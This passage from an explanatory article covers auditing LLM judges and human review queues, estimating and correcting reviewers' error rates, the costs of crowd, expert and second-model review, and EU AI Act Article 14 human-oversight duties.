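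The calibration set has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labelled examples can narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 points, but in their example the judge accepts 30% of answers and the corrected accuracy is zero. The interval is short partly because accuracy can't be negative. For the chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the same formula requires more than 500 examples.

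The method still works if the chatbot's accuracy changes, but not if the judge's error rates do, so rates measured on confident cases can't be used to correct the judge's score on escalated ones. It also isn't yet clear that using an AI judge this way improves precision. In the conference version of the paper, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer.

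The formula also works for human reviewers, and shows why a weak crowd makes a poor auditor. Suppose the crowd from the worked example checks the 8,000 cases the judge kept, of which 5% are wrong. If it has the same two rates there, it will flag 60% of the errors and 15% of the right answers, or about 17% of all cases. That is more than three times the true error rate. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.1725 - 0.15}{0.60 - 0.15} = 0.05,$$

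which is right, but fragile. If the builder had measured the false override rate as 14% instead of 15%, the answer would be 7%. The denominator is the crowd's discernment, so the correction becomes less stable as discernment falls, and with zero discernment it is impossible. Experts should therefore label the kept cases if the builder can afford them. Even a good correction only fixes the estimated rate and doesn't show which labels are wrong.

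### How many human reviews an audit needs

Kim shows how to combine a few human ratings with many AI ratings. The AI rates all $N$ items, people rate a random $n$ of them, and the human ratings correct the AI's average. To match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings alone, Kim's formula works out to

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{R^2}{N} + \frac{1-R^2}{n},$$

where $R^2$ measures how well the AI's ratings predict the human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With an $R^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are as good as 200.

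The savings in human ratings nearly disappear on an escalation queue. If yes and no are equally common and the judge is right 60% of the time, $R^2$ is 0.04, and you need 193 human ratings along with the judge's to match 200 human ratings alone. On the 8,000 cases the judge keeps, where it is right 95% of the time, $R^2$ is 0.81 and 39 human ratings would be enough.

But those 39 are enough only to estimate an average, such as the share of replies that break a rule. They would include about two of the judge's confident errors, too few to show how common such errors are or what kinds of case cause them. Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of item where the AI predicts those ratings poorly. In Kim's calculations, this cut the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.9% when the AI's reliability differed a lot between two groups of items.

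### Replacing the crowd

If the audit shows that the crowd has little discernment, the builder can replace it with experts, trained in-house staff or a stronger model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether a model can replace human labellers. At least three people label the same 50–100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the model and that person match the others' labels. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and passes if, with that allowance, it does significantly better than at least half the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some version of the prompt.

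The test treats the other people's labels as the standard, so a model that makes the same mistakes will do well. For a fallback layer, the comparison group should be experts working separately on escalated cases.

The next table compares some options for the queue of 2,000, assuming each human review takes three minutes, crowd workers earn $15 an hour, and experts earn $150 an hour and are right 85% of the time. The stronger model has the same correction and false override rates as the crowd.

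| Who reviews the 2,000 cases | Errors left | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 800 | $0 |
| Three crowd workers per case | 500 | $4,500 |
| A stronger model | 500 | $0 |
| A stronger model, then an expert where it disagrees with the judge | about 420 | $4,950 |
| One expert per case | 300 | $15,000 |

Here, experts leave 200 fewer errors than the crowd for an extra $10,500, or about $52 per error avoided. That price may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for sorting product photos. Experts can also explain their answers, and the builder can use those explanations to improve the instructions, as in the study of tutors' remarks.

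The stronger model matches the crowd at almost no cost. The combined option also costs little more than the crowd, but no expert sees the 320 errors on which the two models agree. That number could be higher, since models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, according to research by Goel and colleagues that Ghanem cites. Buying the second model from another company may not help much, because companies train on overlapping data. The builder should choose the second model by testing candidates on the judge's known errors. For some tasks, a program that runs code or checks a sum is better still, because it doesn't make the same mistakes as a language model, at least among the kinds of error it can detect.

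Trained in-house staff are harder to assess. A company knows who they are and can keep chatbots off their work computers, and the staff can ask the person who wrote the policy. If they cost $40 an hour, a three-minute review costs $2, slightly less than paying three crowd workers. The choice then depends on whether one trained person is more accurate than the crowd's vote, which the company can measure with the same set of test cases. Training alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy. The airport screeners were trained and certified but still missed about a fifth of the real prohibited items.

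I expect a builder would try the stronger model before paying for any human review, because testing that model costs so little.

### What the law asks of human oversight

The choice may not be purely economic, because the law will require human oversight of some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Besides the power to override the system, discussed earlier, overseers need to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* explains that Article 26(2) also requires overseers to have competence,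 training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A pipeline that only labels training data may fall outside these rules.

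Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate. Its most specific requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with a majority vote, the second person adds little protection if both tend to make the same mistakes.

Lawyers and researchers have questioned whether such duties will work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses too little on the designs and working conditions that cause it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could work through a checklist, which is simple, or test whether overseers are effective in practice, which takes much more expertise.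 A pipeline with trained staff and an override button could pass a checklist even if its reviewers caught no errors.

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Such policies can create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer for a faulty algorithm. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

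Some of the experiments described earlier are more encouraging than Green's conclusion, since people corrected AI mistakes when they had useful evidence and enough time. But the experiments also support Green's demand for evidence, because small changes to the screen or the cases often removed the benefit. An agency could meet part of that demand by publishing its correction and false override rates, and how it chose the test cases, before it starts using the system.
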